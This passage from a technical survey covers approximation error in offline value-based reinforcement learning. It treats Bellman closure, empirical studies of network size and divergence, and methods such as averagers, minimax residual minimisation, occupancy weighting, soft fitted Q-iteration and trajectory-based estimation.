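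Fan and colleagues assume that training finds the minimiser, and in support they cite proofs that gradient methods reach a global minimum when networks have far more weights than data points. Those networks are very different from the sparse ones in the rate theorems. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues contrast their width of about n^{2/5} with the width of order n^{10} needed in an analysis of very wide networks. For a thousand transitions, these widths are about 16 and 10^30 units per layer. The sparse networks also require a limit on the number of non-zero weights, which makes optimisation harder. The convergence proofs therefore do not show that gradient descent finds the minimiser assumed in the rate theorems.

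## Experiments that vary the function class

In a problem with a known solution, an experimenter can enlarge the function class and measure the error at each size. Munos and Szepesvári did this with polynomials, and the error fell and then rose, as their bound predicts. Experiments with neural networks are harder to interpret because the true Q-function is usually unknown and many studies report only the final policy's performance.

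### Polynomials of rising degree

The test problem is deciding when to replace a product that wears out, such as a car. The state x is its accumulated use. In each period the owner either keeps the product and pays a maintenance cost of 4x, or pays 30 to replace it. Use then increases by a random amount with a mean of 2. With γ = 0.6, the best policy is to replace the product once x exceeds 4.87. The optimal value function, which has an exact formula, falls from -18.7 for a new product to -48.7 at the threshold and stays constant beyond it.

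Munos and Szepesvári ran 20 rounds of fitted value iteration on states between 0 and 10, with polynomials of degree up to 50. They used three sample sizes: 100 states with 10 simulated outcomes per action, 100 states with 100 outcomes, and 1,000 states with 10 outcomes. For each setting, they measured the largest difference between the final value function and the optimal one, and averaged it over 100 runs. Nearly all of this error comes from the regressions, because stopping after 20 rounds contributes only about 0.002 (an initial error of 50 multiplied by 0.6^20).

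As the degree increased, the error first fell, because richer polynomials approximate the targets better, and then rose, because the polynomials began to fit the noise in the labels. Larger samples reduced this overfitting, so the rise began at a higher degree. The experiment measures the total error rather than the approximation error alone, but the theory predicts both effects. The theory does not predict the best degree, because the constants in its bounds are far too large.

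Some of the error persists at the replacement threshold, where the slope of the optimal value function jumps from -4 to 0. The best possible error of a polynomial approximation falls quickly with degree when the function is smooth, but near a kink it falls only in inverse proportion to the degree. For this kink it is about 0.28 at degree 10 and 0.07 at degree 40. In separate runs with degree 5, the average error had a visible peak at the threshold. Munos and Szepesvári compare this peak to the Gibbs phenomenon, the slow convergence of Fourier series near a point where a function is not smooth.

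The kink arises because the Bellman operator for state values takes the maximum over keeping and replacing as its last step. Fitting Q-values would smooth it, because the Q-function for keeping the product averages over the random wear after taking the maximum. Its slope is therefore continuous, and only its second derivative jumps. The error of the best polynomial approximation then falls as the inverse square of the degree.

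The plots show the error in the value function because the policy's loss vanished too quickly to be informative. The greedy policy depends only on where keeping and replacing appear equally good. A moderate error in the values moves this threshold only slightly, and the wrong choice near the threshold loses little. An experiment that measured only the policy's performance would therefore have shown almost no effect of the degree. The value error still bounds the policy's loss, which can be at most 2γ/(1-γ) = 3 times as large.

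### Small problems with known Q-functions

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used the same approach for neural networks in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*. They tested networks with two hidden layers of 4 to 256 units each on eight problems with finitely many states, including grid worlds, a pendulum and a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. One version of fitted Q-iteration computed the exact Bellman update at every state-action pair and fitted the network to all of them, so it had no sampling error. A second version used sampled transitions, and a third added a replay memory.

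In the exact version, small networks often settled on functions much further from Q* than the projection of Q* onto the class, which is its best least-squares approximation there. The class contained a good approximation, but repeated fitting did not find it. Larger networks reduced the gap and earned higher returns. Comparing the result with the projection measures the effect of approximation error directly. The pattern is what a failure of closure would produce, since small networks have to represent every intermediate target as well as the final answer.

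The gap is better understood as an accumulated consequence of the inherent Bellman error than as "roughly the inherent Bellman error", as Fu and colleagues call it. In the one-state class {0, 1, 10}, the inherent Bellman error is 1, while the gap is 10 or 0 depending on the starting function. The measured gap does give a lower bound, because if repeated fitting settles at a distance e from Q*, the recursion over rounds implies that some one-step error was at least (1-γ)e.

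Divergence, defined as a largest Q-value more than ten times too large, occurred in 0.9 per cent of the experiments with function approximation. An appendix argues that unbounded divergence is impossible for linear classes when the data give positive weight to every state and action. The two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy refutes this. The argument assumes a fixed limit on the one-step error, but in that example the error grows with the parameter. The low rate of divergence for these networks and problems is therefore not guaranteed for others.

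To study sampling error, Fu and colleagues saved the sequence of Q-functions from an ordinary run and fitted the same targets again with different amounts of data. More data reduced the error on fresh transitions, which confirmed that the networks overfit. Too many gradient steps per sample also lowered returns. Larger networks still performed better, because the bias of small networks did more harm than the extra overfitting of large ones. Larger networks also learned faster and performed better on three simulated robot tasks, where return was the only measure.

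One experiment tested the effect of changing targets by replacing TQ with αTQ + (1-α)Q, which moves only a fraction α of the way to the full update. Most networks did best with the full update, but the two smallest ended slightly better with a small α. The worst-case bound does not predict this advantage. For a convex class, partial updates multiply the one-step error by α, but they also slow the contraction, so errors persist 1/α times as long. These effects cancel, so the bound on the final error stays at ε/(1-γ).

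These 2019 results suggested that a large enough network would remove most of the problem. But the networks were small by current standards, and the exact version had access to every state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) had already reported a less favourable effect of network size in experiments on Atari games.

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of the deep Q-network on 57 games, using four network sizes and 336 settings in all. They repeated each setting three times per game, for more than 57,000 runs. With rewards between -1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, V_max is 100, so any larger estimate must be wrong. The estimates never grew without limit, but they exceeded 100 in many runs, and some exceeded a million before returning to plausible levels. With ordinary Q-learning labels and no frozen target network, estimates exceeded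 100 in 61 per cent of runs. This happened more often with larger networks, although the team had expected them to behave more like tables and be more stable.

This test detects only gross overestimates, so an estimate below 100 may still be badly wrong. It also mixes approximation error with sampling error and incomplete training, both of which the exact experiments removed. The two studies are therefore compatible, because larger networks can represent the targets better and still be more likely to produce extreme values when they are trained with a few gradient steps on noisy data instead of being fitted exactly.

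The same paper contains a much simpler experiment in which enlarging the class does help. Van Hasselt and colleagues add a second parameter u to the two-state example, changing the values from w and 2w to w(1+u) and w(2+u). The estimates at first seem to diverge but then converge to zero. The larger class can work because it comes arbitrarily close to every pair of values, so its inherent Bellman error is zero.

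### Features from trained networks

A network trained on a task might supply good features even if repeated fitting with the whole network is unreliable. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues tested this on six standard control tasks in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021). They trained an agent on each task, kept its final policy, and used the last hidden layer of its value network as a fixed set of features. The network's estimate of the policy's value is linear in these features, so some linear function of them should be close to the policy's true value function.

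They then estimated the value of that policy from recorded data. Every dataset combined a million transitions from the policy itself with transitions from random behaviour or weaker policies. Besides fitted Q-iteration, they used least-squares temporal differences, which solves directly for the fixed point of the fitting. The table gives its root-mean-square error on two simulated robot tasks, hopping (Hopper) and walking (Walker2d). The true values average 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d.

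| Random transitions added | Error on Hopper | Error on Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

Adding data made the estimates worse. On Walker2d, the error rose from 4 to 20 per cent of the average value. Fitted Q-iteration also became less accurate, and in some cases its error grew exponentially with the number of rounds. When the added million transitions came from one of four weaker policies, its error exceeded 1,000 in 9 of the 24 combinations of task and policy. In 19 of the 24, the error was larger than the difference in value between the two policies, so the estimate was too inaccurate to show reliably which policy was better. These figures use the best of five regularisation strengths, chosen using the true values, which a user would not know.

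A lack of closure is a more plausible cause than poor coverage in the usual sense. The same linear function now has to fit targets at many states that the policy under evaluation rarely visits, and errors there can affect the function's values elsewhere. Poor coverage cannot be the main cause, because even with two million random transitions, a third of the data comes from that policy. Any state-action pair on the policy's trajectories is therefore at most about three times as common under the policy as in the data.

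Wang and colleagues give a formula in which each round multiplies the previous error in the coefficients by γL. The matrix L depends on the features at the recorded state-action pairs and at the pairs that follow them. In the two-state example, L is the number 1.2. Closure under the policy's Bellman operator prevents repeated multiplication from amplifying the predictions. Without closure, their guarantee requires the data to match the policy closely. In every direction of feature space, the mean square of the features at the following pairs may be at most C times their mean square in the data, for some C below 1/γ². With γ = 0.99, this allows an increase of only about 2 per cent.

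The experiment measures the error of the final value estimate, not the one-step approximation error. The theory predicts that one-step errors can be amplified and explains why small changes in the data may be enough to cause this, but it does not identify which datasets will.

*Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains features to satisfy closure. The method uses the fact that a linear class is closed under a policy's operator if linear functions of the current features can predict both the expected reward and the discounted expected features at the next step. The error in these predictions bounds how far the Bellman update of a linear function can be from the class. Measuring this error is one of the few practical ways to assess the inherent Bellman error of trained features, although with random transitions the raw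 loss also includes noise in the next features.

On control tasks with image inputs, features from two earlier methods sometimes produced errors that grew with more rounds of fitting. The features trained for closure were more stable. The instability returned when Chang and colleagues removed either the closure objective or the part of the loss that encourages the features to vary in every direction.

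A network's size does not determine what it can fit late in training, either. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests this by saving networks during 50 million frames of training on five Atari games. It then trains each saved network for 10,000 steps to imitate another network with random weights, and uses the remaining error to measure how well the saved network can still fit a new target. The approximation bounds have no term for a loss of this ability.

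### Wider networks and bootstrapped targets

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained much larger networks in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, varying the width of Q-networks from 256 to 4,096 units on simulated robot tasks. They measured the squared difference between label and prediction on the training data and on held-out transitions. On a task in which a humanoid robot crawls, wider networks reduced both errors, with no sign of the usual overfitting, in which a larger model fits the training data better but new data worse.

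Small networks showed another kind of overfitting. At widths of 256 and 512, larger batches reduced the training error but left the held-out error unchanged or made it worse. Preston Fu and colleagues attribute this to poor targets. A narrow network cannot adjust its value at one state without changing its values at others, so fitting the current labels more closely can make the labels for the next round worse.

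They tested this explanation with a second, passive network, which learned from the main network's labels but produced none itself. When the main network was narrow, the held-out error stayed relatively high even for a wide passive network. When the main network was wide, passive networks of 512 or 1,024 units could match its labels quite well. The error depended more on the width of the network that produced the labels than on the width of the one that fitted them.

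In the experiment, the wider network produced targets that were easier to fit, which the worst-case theory does not predict. If F_1 produces the targets and F_2 fits them, the relevant quantity in the theory is d(TF_1, F_2), the largest distance from any possible target to F_2. Enlarging F_1 adds targets, which can increase this distance but cannot reduce it. The functions that training finds are therefore very different from the worst ones in the class. However, the experiment measured the squared difference between label and prediction, which includes the noise in the labels. This noise changes with the network that produces the labels, so the measurement does not isolate approximation error.

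*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) gives a bound that does predict a benefit from width. The bound splits the squared one-step error into the error left by imperfect training, the approximation error of the network's learned features, and the estimation error. With the dimension and number of actions fixed, the approximation error is at most of order 1/m + 1/n + 1/b, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the width, n the number of recorded transitions and b the replay batch size. The bound improves with larger batches at every width, whereas Preston Fu and colleagues found that larger batches can harm narrow networks. The results are compatible because the bound applies to a given target, while the harm comes from changes in the targets.

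### When larger networks do not help

Even a small one-step error can accumulate over a long task. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* on a simulated combination lock, a row of 256 to 4,096 states. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared one-step labels with labels that add up the rewards of 64 steps before using a Q-value. The optimal Q-function is the same in both cases, but with the 64-step labels, information passes through 64 times fewer regressions.

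This experiment measures both the distance from the current target and the distance from the true Q*. Because the lock is deterministic, the labels contain no noise, so the distance from the target is the error in fitting the exact Bellman update. This error was similar for the two methods. The distance from Q* was much larger with one-step labels, and it grew with the number of steps to the end of the lock. Larger networks gave little or no improvement.

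The recursion without discounting predicts this pattern. If each regression adds an error of size ε and these errors never shrink, a chain of 4,096 regressions can accumulate an error of 4,096ε. When each label spans 64 steps, the chain has only 64 regressions and can accumulate 64ε. A larger function class helps only to the extent that it reduces ε. The similar fitting errors suggest that incomplete training may matter as much as what the class can represent.

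Park and colleagues found the same limit on four difficult robot tasks with up to a billion recorded transitions. Networks with 591 million parameters, 35 times as many as the standard ones, improved performance on some tasks but did not solve them. In some cases performance levelled off or fell. With networks of the original size, multi-step labels substantially improved many of the results. These robot experiments measure only the final policy's success, so they cannot separate approximation error from other causes.

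Increasing a network's size can sharply reduce performance. In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained Q-functions with 0.4 million to 26 million parameters on 25 robot tasks. For existing methods, performance fell by an average of 10.6 per cent from the smallest size to the largest. In one set of tasks, the success rate of a plain transformer (a network that uses learned attention weights to combine its inputs) fell from 46 per cent to 6 per cent. The larger transformers concentrated their attention on a few inputs and produced jagged Q-functions.

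The theory allows such a decline because a larger class can have a larger inherent Bellman error, but that is probably not the explanation here. Dong and colleagues added a loss term that keeps attention spread over more inputs and a learned marker that distinguishes states from actions. With these changes, performance rose by 43 per cent from the smallest network to the largest. The network could represent almost the same functions as before, so the improvement must come mainly from a change in which functions training selects. They again measured the success rate and did not estimate the distance from any Bellman update.

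*Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds that the training procedure matters. On two tasks, a running dog and a running humanoid, larger Q-networks gave the most stable results when a better architecture was combined with a training procedure that keeps only some of the network's connections and changes which ones during training. Neither a better architecture nor a better training procedure was enough on its own to make these networks reliable. The approximation bounds cannot predict this interaction because they describe which functions are in F, not which of them gradient descent will find.

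## Methods that need less than closure

The lower bounds rule out general guarantees from realizability and concentrability alone, but not guarantees for methods that add some condition other than closure. These methods restrict the fitting step, add a second function class, reweight the regression or make stronger assumptions about the data. In most of them, an ordinary approximation error, such as the distance from F to Q*, replaces the inherent Bellman error.

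### Averagers

In the two-state example, the fitted values can change by more than the labels do. If the labels at x_1 and x_2 are y_1 and y_2, least squares gives θ' = (y_1 + 2y_2)/5, so raising both labels by 1 raises the fitted value at x_2 by 2 × 3/5 = 1.2. The Bellman operator shrinks differences by a factor of γ, but the fit can then multiply them by 1.2. With γ = 0.9, the combined factor is 1.08, which is greater than 1.

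Gordon, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, avoided this by allowing only fitting steps that cannot expand differences. The main examples are averagers, in which every fitted value is a weighted average of the labels, with non-negative weights that do not depend on the labels. If no label changes by more than d, then no fitted value does either. Let M be the fitting step with unlimited data, which turns a target into a fitted function. For any two Q-functions,

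‖MTQ - MTQ'‖_∞ ≤ ‖TQ - TQ'‖_∞ ≤ γ ‖Q - Q'‖_∞.

The combined map MT is a γ-contraction, so the rounds converge to a single function q with q = MTq. Since TQ* = Q*,

‖q - Q*‖_∞ ≤ ‖MTq - MTQ*‖_∞ + ‖MQ* - Q*‖_∞ ≤ γ ‖q - Q*‖_∞ + ‖MQ* - Q*‖_∞.

Now let f be a function that M leaves unchanged, and suppose it lies within ε of Q* everywhere. Then MQ* is within ε of Mf = f, which is within ε of Q*, so the last term is at most 2ε. This gives

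‖q - Q*‖_∞ ≤ 2ε/(1-γ).

This bound does not involve any intermediate target. For functions that are constant on groups of state-action pairs, M leaves every member of F unchanged, so ε is the distance from F to Q*. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) proves the 2ε step for this case and shows that Q* is the only fixed point when F contains it. The loss of the greedy policy for q, including the loss from its first action, is at most 2/(1-γ) times the largest error in q, and therefore at most 4ε/(1-γ)².

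The improvement over the inherent Bellman error can be large. Suppose the state lies between 0 and 1 and moves right by 0.005 per step until it reaches 1. The reward is 0.1s, γ is 0.9, and F contains the functions that are constant on each of 100 equal bins, with values between -10 and 10. Each step is half the width of a bin, so functions that alternate between 10 and -10 from bin to bin again make the inherent Bellman error about 9 in the maximum norm. But Q* has a slope of at most 0.1/(1-0.9) = 1, so some member of F is within 0.005 of it, and the fitted function ends up within 0.1 of Q*.

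Requiring the regressor to be an averager restricts the function class. Nearest-neighbour averaging, kernel averaging, fixed bins and trees with fixed splits are averagers, while ordinary linear regression and neural networks generally are not. An averager cannot predict values outside the range of its labels, and bins become impractical in high dimensions.

The argument also uses the largest error, which finite data can keep small only if every group has enough transitions. Jiang and Xie describe a version for weighted errors that treats the fit as exact value iteration in an averaged decision process, where each state-action pair has the average reward and transitions of its group. The data must then cover the states that policies reach in the averaged process, which can include states that no policy reaches in the real one.

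### A second class for the targets

Another approach drops the rounds altogether and looks for the function in F with the smallest Bellman residual, ‖f - Tf‖_σ. The obstacle is the variance term that appears when the same function supplies both the prediction and the label. Write

L(g; f) = E[ (g(s, a) - r - γ max_{a'} f(s', a'))² ]

for the expected loss of g in predicting the labels that f generates. With deterministic rewards, the naive loss L(f; f) is the squared residual plus γ² times the average variance of the best next value, so minimising it can favour the wrong function. Suppose a starting state leads with equal probability to A, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or to B, which gives nothing and ends it. With one action and γ = 0.9, the true values are 4.5, 10 and 0. If 80 per cent of the data start in the first state and 10 per cent in each of the others, the true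 function has a naive loss of 0.8 × 4.5² = 16.2, all of it variance. A function that assigns 4.5, 5 and 5 has no variance and a loss of only 5, so it wins.

A simulator would solve the problem by drawing two independent next states for the same state and action. Multiplying the prediction errors on the two resulting labels, instead of squaring one of them, gives the squared residual on average. Jiang and Xie trace this idea to a 1995 paper by Leemon Baird. Recorded data rarely provide the second next state, because the same state seldom appears twice in a large state space.

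The alternative is to estimate the variance term and subtract it. That term is the loss of the best possible predictor of f's labels, which is Tf, so

‖f - Tf‖_σ² = L(f; f) - min_g L(g; f),

where g ranges over all functions. With a finite sample, g has to come from some limited class G. Replacing the expectations with averages L_D over the data gives the minimax objective that Chen and Jiang analyse:

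min_{f in F} max_{g in G} [ L_D(f; f) - L_D(g; f) ].

In the example, the best predictor of the true function's labels also has a loss of 16.2. Subtracting it leaves 0 for the true function and 5 for the other.

With unlimited data, the inner maximum equals ‖f - Tf‖_σ² minus the squared distance from Tf to G. If G lacks the target, the objective therefore understates the residual of f. The function f̂ that minimises the objective satisfies

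‖f̂ - Tf̂‖_σ² ≤ min_{f in F} ‖f - Tf‖_σ² + d(TF, G)².

If F contains a function within ε of Q* everywhere, the first term on the right is at most (1+γ)²ε². F therefore only has to contain a good approximation to Q*, while G has to contain good approximations to every function in TF, the set of Bellman updates of functions in F. Enlarging G never increases d(TF, G), but it does increase the estimation error. Enlarging F can still add updates that are not in G, unless G already contains the update of every bounded function, as the Lipschitz class does when rewards and transitions are smooth.

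When G = F, the inner maximum is never negative, because g = f is allowed, and it is zero exactly when f is the best fit to its own labels. Chen and Jiang show that if the minimax value is zero, the solution is a fixed point of fitted Q-iteration, and that any fixed point of fitted Q-iteration also solves the minimax problem. If the value is positive, fitted Q-iteration has no fixed point, but the minimax problem still has a solution.

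Using the same class for F and G can cancel real errors, as the one-state class F = {0, 1, 10} shows. There Tq = 0.9q, so the squared residuals are 0, 0.01 and 1. With G = F, the best predictor of the label 0.9 is 1 and the best predictor of the label 9 is 10, so subtraction cancels both nonzero residuals and all three functions tie at zero. If G instead contains every number from 0 to 10, nothing cancels and the method picks 0, the right answer, even though F is still not closed.

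For a linear class with G = F, the minimax solution has a closed form and is the fixed point that least-squares temporal differences computes. Jiang and Xie explain that this method can succeed under realizability alone, provided that the matrix it inverts is far from singular. In the two-state example, that matrix is the scalar 2.5 - 3γ, which is -0.2 at γ = 0.9. Solving for θ means dividing by this scalar, which multiplies the size of sampling errors in the equation by five.

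Minimising the residual also removes a factor of 1/(1-γ) from the loss bound. Jiang and Xie show that the greedy policy for f̂ loses at most 2√C/(1-γ) times the residual of f̂, because errors do not accumulate over rounds. At γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 20√C. Chen and Jiang prove a sample size bound proportional to C ln(|F||G|/η)/(ε²(1-γ)⁴), which has the same form as the bound for fitted Q-iteration under closure. Jiang and Xie's sharper inequality reduces the fourth power to a square, so moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies the required sample size by 100 instead of 10,000.

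The main drawback of the minimax approach is computational, since it requires training two functions against each other, whereas fitted Q-iteration needs only ordinary regressions. Jiang and Xie report some successes with neural networks but say the optimisation can be difficult to tune. The second class, G, also does not avoid the lower bounds, because for the hard family of Foster and colleagues it would have to be about as large as a closed class.

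For evaluating a fixed policy π, the second class can hold weights instead of targets. The error in the policy's estimated value equals the average of f - T^πf over the state-action pairs that π visits, divided by 1-γ. This average contains no square and so has no variance term, which means one can choose f to keep the weighted average of f - T^πf near zero for every weight function in a class W. Jiang and Xie show that if F contains Q^π and W contains the ratio of the policy's visit frequencies to the data's, this guarantees an accurate estimate of the policy's overall value, though not of Q^π at each state and action.

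### Weighting by the policy's own visits

The same ratio can also stabilise fitted Q-evaluation, which is fitted Q-iteration with a fixed policy. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, attribute the instability to a mismatch of norms. Projection onto a closed convex class cannot expand distances in the σ-weighted norm, but the Bellman operator T^π can. They therefore carry out each regression in a norm where T^π contracts.

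Suppose a controller starts in a state drawn from the data, follows π, and stops after each step with probability 1-b. Let ν be the distribution of the state-action pair at which it stops. Moving one step further from ν gives a distribution that is nowhere more than 1/b times ν, since a fraction b of the controllers take that step anyway. Squaring an average never gives more than averaging the squares, so

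‖T^πQ - T^πQ'‖_ν² ≤ γ² × (average of (Q - Q')² one step later) ≤ (γ²/b) ‖Q - Q'‖_ν².

For b > γ², T^π is a contraction with factor γ/√b, and projection in the same norm preserves it. The rounds therefore converge to a function q in F with

‖q - Q^π‖_ν ≤ (distance from F to Q^π in the ν-norm) / (1 - γ/√b).

The distance to the policy's own Q-function replaces the inherent Bellman error. Setting b = γ gives a contraction factor of √γ, so the multiplier is about 19 for γ = 0.9 and 199 for γ = 0.99. As b approaches 1, these multipliers fall toward 10 and 100, but the weights may vary more across the data.

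In practice, the user multiplies each squared error in the regression by the ratio of ν to σ and changes nothing else. In the two-state example, let w be the weight on x_1 and 1-w the weight on x_2. The fit then minimises

w(θ' - 2γθ)² + (1-w)(2θ' - 2γθ)²,

which gives θ' = θ × 2γ(2-w)/(4-3w). At γ = 0.9, the factor is below 1 when w is below 1/3.

| Source of the weights, γ = 0.9 | w | Factor per round | θ after 50 rounds, starting from 1 |
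|---|---|---|---|
| Data, half in each state | 0.5 | 1.08 | 47 |
| Threshold | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted visits, b = 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Long-run visits | 0 | 0.9 | 0.005 |

The discounted weight on x_1 is 0.05 because the controller starts there half the time and stops immediately with probability 0.1. The weights need not be accurate here, since any regression that gives x_2 more than twice the weight of x_1 converges.

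Weighting also moves the fixed point when the class does not contain the true value function. With a reward of 1 at x_1 and γ = 0.83, the unweighted fixed point is θ = 50, although the true values are 1 and 0. With b = γ, the weight on x_1 is 0.085 and the fixed point is θ = 0.15. The ν-norm error of this fixed point is 0.38, compared with 0.29 for the best function in the class.

This approach requires estimating the ratio, which requires the data to cover everywhere the policy goes. Van der Laan and Kallus find that, up to constants, errors in the weights affect one round by at most the relative weight error times the largest gap between the current target and its projection onto F. Exact weights or exact closure would each remove this effect. If F contains Q^π, the gap shrinks as the iterates approach Q^π, and small weight errors have an even smaller effect on the final error. For functions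 of d variables with smoothness s, a relative weight error of e contributes an amount of order e^{1+2s/d}. With s = 1 and d = 2, an error of 0.1 contributes on the order of 0.01.

The theory requires a convex class, which excludes ordinary neural networks of fixed width. The weights can come from any estimator. Van der Laan and Kallus use one that fits the ratio through a separate sequence of regression-like steps and needs only a class that contains the true ratio. Their combined guarantee therefore replaces closure with two realizability conditions, one for Q^π and one for the ratio.

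The experiments support the explanation more strongly than they show a practical gain. On a seven-state example adapted from Baird and on randomly generated decision processes with exact weights, the weighted method stayed stable, while the unweighted one converged slowly or diverged as the mismatch or the discount factor grew. The CartPole balancing task tested estimated weights on 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions each, with γ = 0.98. Weighting reduced the average error in the policy's value from 6.00 to 5.15, or by 14 per cent, and helped in 44 of the 50 datasets. The effective sample size after weighting was typically 76 per cent of the original, so the weights were fairly even and there was little mismatch to correct. The task does not show how the method behaves when the data come from a very different policy.

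### From evaluation to control

Choosing a policy is harder than evaluating one because the greedy policy and the right weights change from round to round. Even with fixed weights, the argument fails because of the maximum in T. Suppose two Q-functions differ only at an action that the current policy never takes, so their distance in that policy's norm is zero. If that action has the highest value under one of them, their Bellman updates differ, so T increases the distance from zero to a positive number.

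Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness*, replace the maximum with a smooth function. Given a reference policy π_ref and a temperature τ > 0, the value of a state becomes

V_τ(s) = τ log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

The corresponding policy chooses each action with probability proportional to π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ). If two actions have values 1 and 0 and the reference policy picks them equally often, V_τ is 0.93 at τ = 0.1, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10. V_τ is close to the maximum action value when the temperature is low and close to the average under the reference policy when it is high.

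The derivative of V_τ with respect to each action's value is the probability that the soft policy takes that action. A small change in Q therefore changes the soft Bellman update as if the policy were fixed. Near the soft-optimal function, the update behaves like the evaluation operator of the soft-optimal policy, which contracts by a factor of √γ in the norm weighted by that policy's discounted visit frequencies. This approximation worsens in proportion to the distance from the solution divided by τ, so the region of contraction shrinks as the temperature falls.

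Temperature annealing gets the algorithm into this region. At a high enough temperature, the soft policy stays close to π_ref whatever Q is, and the projected update satisfies a contraction bound over the whole class, so the algorithm can start from any function in the class. It runs several regressions, lowers the temperature by a constant factor and continues from the latest function, so that each solution lies within the next region of contraction. For example, multiplying the temperature by about 0.79 at each of 20 steps lowers it from τ = 10 to τ = 0.1. At each temperature, the algorithm estimates new weights from its starting function and uses them for every regression.

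Van der Laan and Kallus prove that, without assuming closure, this procedure converges from any starting function to the soft-optimal Q-function at any chosen positive temperature. For exact convergence under their regularity conditions, F has to contain the solution at the final temperature but not at the earlier ones. Their finite-sample bounds separate the errors due to optimisation, regression, the estimated ratios and approximation. They also run controlled experiments to examine the effects of reweighting and annealing separately.

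Stopping at a positive temperature adds an error. With two actions and an even reference policy, V_τ is at most τ log 2 below the maximum. The soft-optimal function is therefore within γτ(log 2)/(1-γ) of Q*, a bound of 0.62 for γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1. To remove this error, the algorithm can switch to the ordinary maximum at some positive temperature and estimate new weights after every round. The proof for this last stage also requires a margin condition, which limits how often the best two actions are nearly tied. Without this condition, a tiny error in Q could abruptly change the greedy policy and its visit frequencies.

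### Comparing candidates in pairs

The averager argument needs only realizability, but it restricts F to functions that are constant within groups. Xie and Jiang use a tournament to extend it to any finite class, and Foster and colleagues cite this method as working without closure. The tournament builds on the fact that any two functions define a grouping that can represent both.

1. Take two candidates f and f' from F and round their values to a fine grid.
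2. Put two state-action pairs in the same group if they have the same rounded value under f and the same rounded value under f'.
3. Fit the labels generated by f with one value per group, and record the root-mean-square distance between f and this fit as f's score against f'.
4. Repeat for every pair of candidates, and choose the function whose worst score is smallest.

Suppose F contains Q*. Every grouping that involves Q* can represent it up to rounding, so Q* scores close to zero in all its comparisons. A bad candidate may score well against other wrong functions, but this does no harm because it is also compared with Q*. In that comparison, the grouping contains Q* and the fitting step is an averager, so Q* is nearly the only fixed point and the bad candidate scores poorly.

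In the two-state example with candidates θ = 0 and θ = 1, the function with θ = 1 puts the two states in separate groups. It generates labels of 1.8 at both states, but its own values are 1 and 2, so its score is 0.58. The function with θ = 0 has a score of zero, so the method selects it.

Comparing functions in pairs requires fewer groups than building one grouping for the whole class. If each function takes k rounded values, a grouping that represents all of F can need k^|F| groups, while a pair needs at most k². Even k² can be large. For γ = 0.9, C = 4 and a target loss of 0.1 V_max, the proof uses a grid with 32,000 values, so a pair can need up to about a billion groups.

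If ε_F is the largest-difference distance from F to Q*, Xie and Jiang bound the loss by

(4 + 8√C) ε_F/(1-γ)² + ε V_max,

given a number of transitions of order C² ln(|F|/η)/(ε⁴(1-γ)⁸), up to logarithmic factors. Realizability replaces closure completely, but the data requirements are much heavier. Halving ε takes 16 times as many transitions, and moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 takes 10^8 times as many. Half of the power of 1/ε comes from the number of groups and half from the usual regression rate.

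The coverage condition is also stricter. Here C is the product of two constants. The first requires every action to have at least a certain probability in every state in the data. The second limits how much more likely any state can be after a single transition than it is in the data. If transitions are deterministic, each state that a transition can reach must make up at least a fixed share of the data, which limits the number of such states.

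This strictness comes from the grouping. Within a group, the averaged process mixes the transitions of all its members, so errors can propagate along paths that no policy actually follows. A bound on single transitions still holds after this averaging, but a bound on the usual concentrability coefficient may not. The hard family of Foster and colleagues shows the difference. Both candidate functions give all intermediate states the same value, so the tournament puts those states in one group. The averaged update then leaves each candidate unchanged there, so both score zero and the method cannot choose between them.

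The tournament compares every pair, so it is impractical for training a neural network. Xie and Jiang think it is more realistic to use it to choose among Q-functions that other methods have already produced, for instance with different network sizes. Twenty candidates require only 400 scores. The guarantee then requires one of the twenty to be close to Q*, but the set does not have to be closed.

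### Whole trajectories

Foster and colleagues asked whether complete trajectories would help where separate transitions do not. For linear classes and episodes of H steps, they do. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, assume that the Q-function of every policy is linear in d known features and that the data have a concentrability coefficient of C_0. If the learner also knows the policy that generated the data, it can estimate the value of any policy to within ε from a number of trajectories of order

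C_0⁵ H⁷ d³/ε²,

up to logarithms. For choosing a policy, they improve an earlier result to C_0³ H⁷ d³/ε², and the learner no longer needs to know the data-generating policy.

Even if every policy's Q-function is linear in the features, the class of linear functions may not be closed under the Bellman update. Suppose that in one state, the action "up" gives a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, while "down" gives 0.5 now and 0.5 at the next step. Both actions are worth 1 under every policy, so they can have identical features. But if the current estimate of the next state's value is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the one-step targets are 1 for "up" and 0.8 for "down", and no function of identical features can fit both.

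The solution is to skip states where the choice of action makes little difference. The label adds up the recorded rewards until the trajectory reaches a state where the choice matters, then adds an estimated value for that state. In the example, the label for "down" becomes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which equals the label for "up". Computing this label requires trajectories, because separate transitions do not show what happened next along the same path. Tkachuk and colleagues build on earlier work showing that the right skipping rule turns the problem into a linear decision process, where every target is linear and closure is therefore restored.

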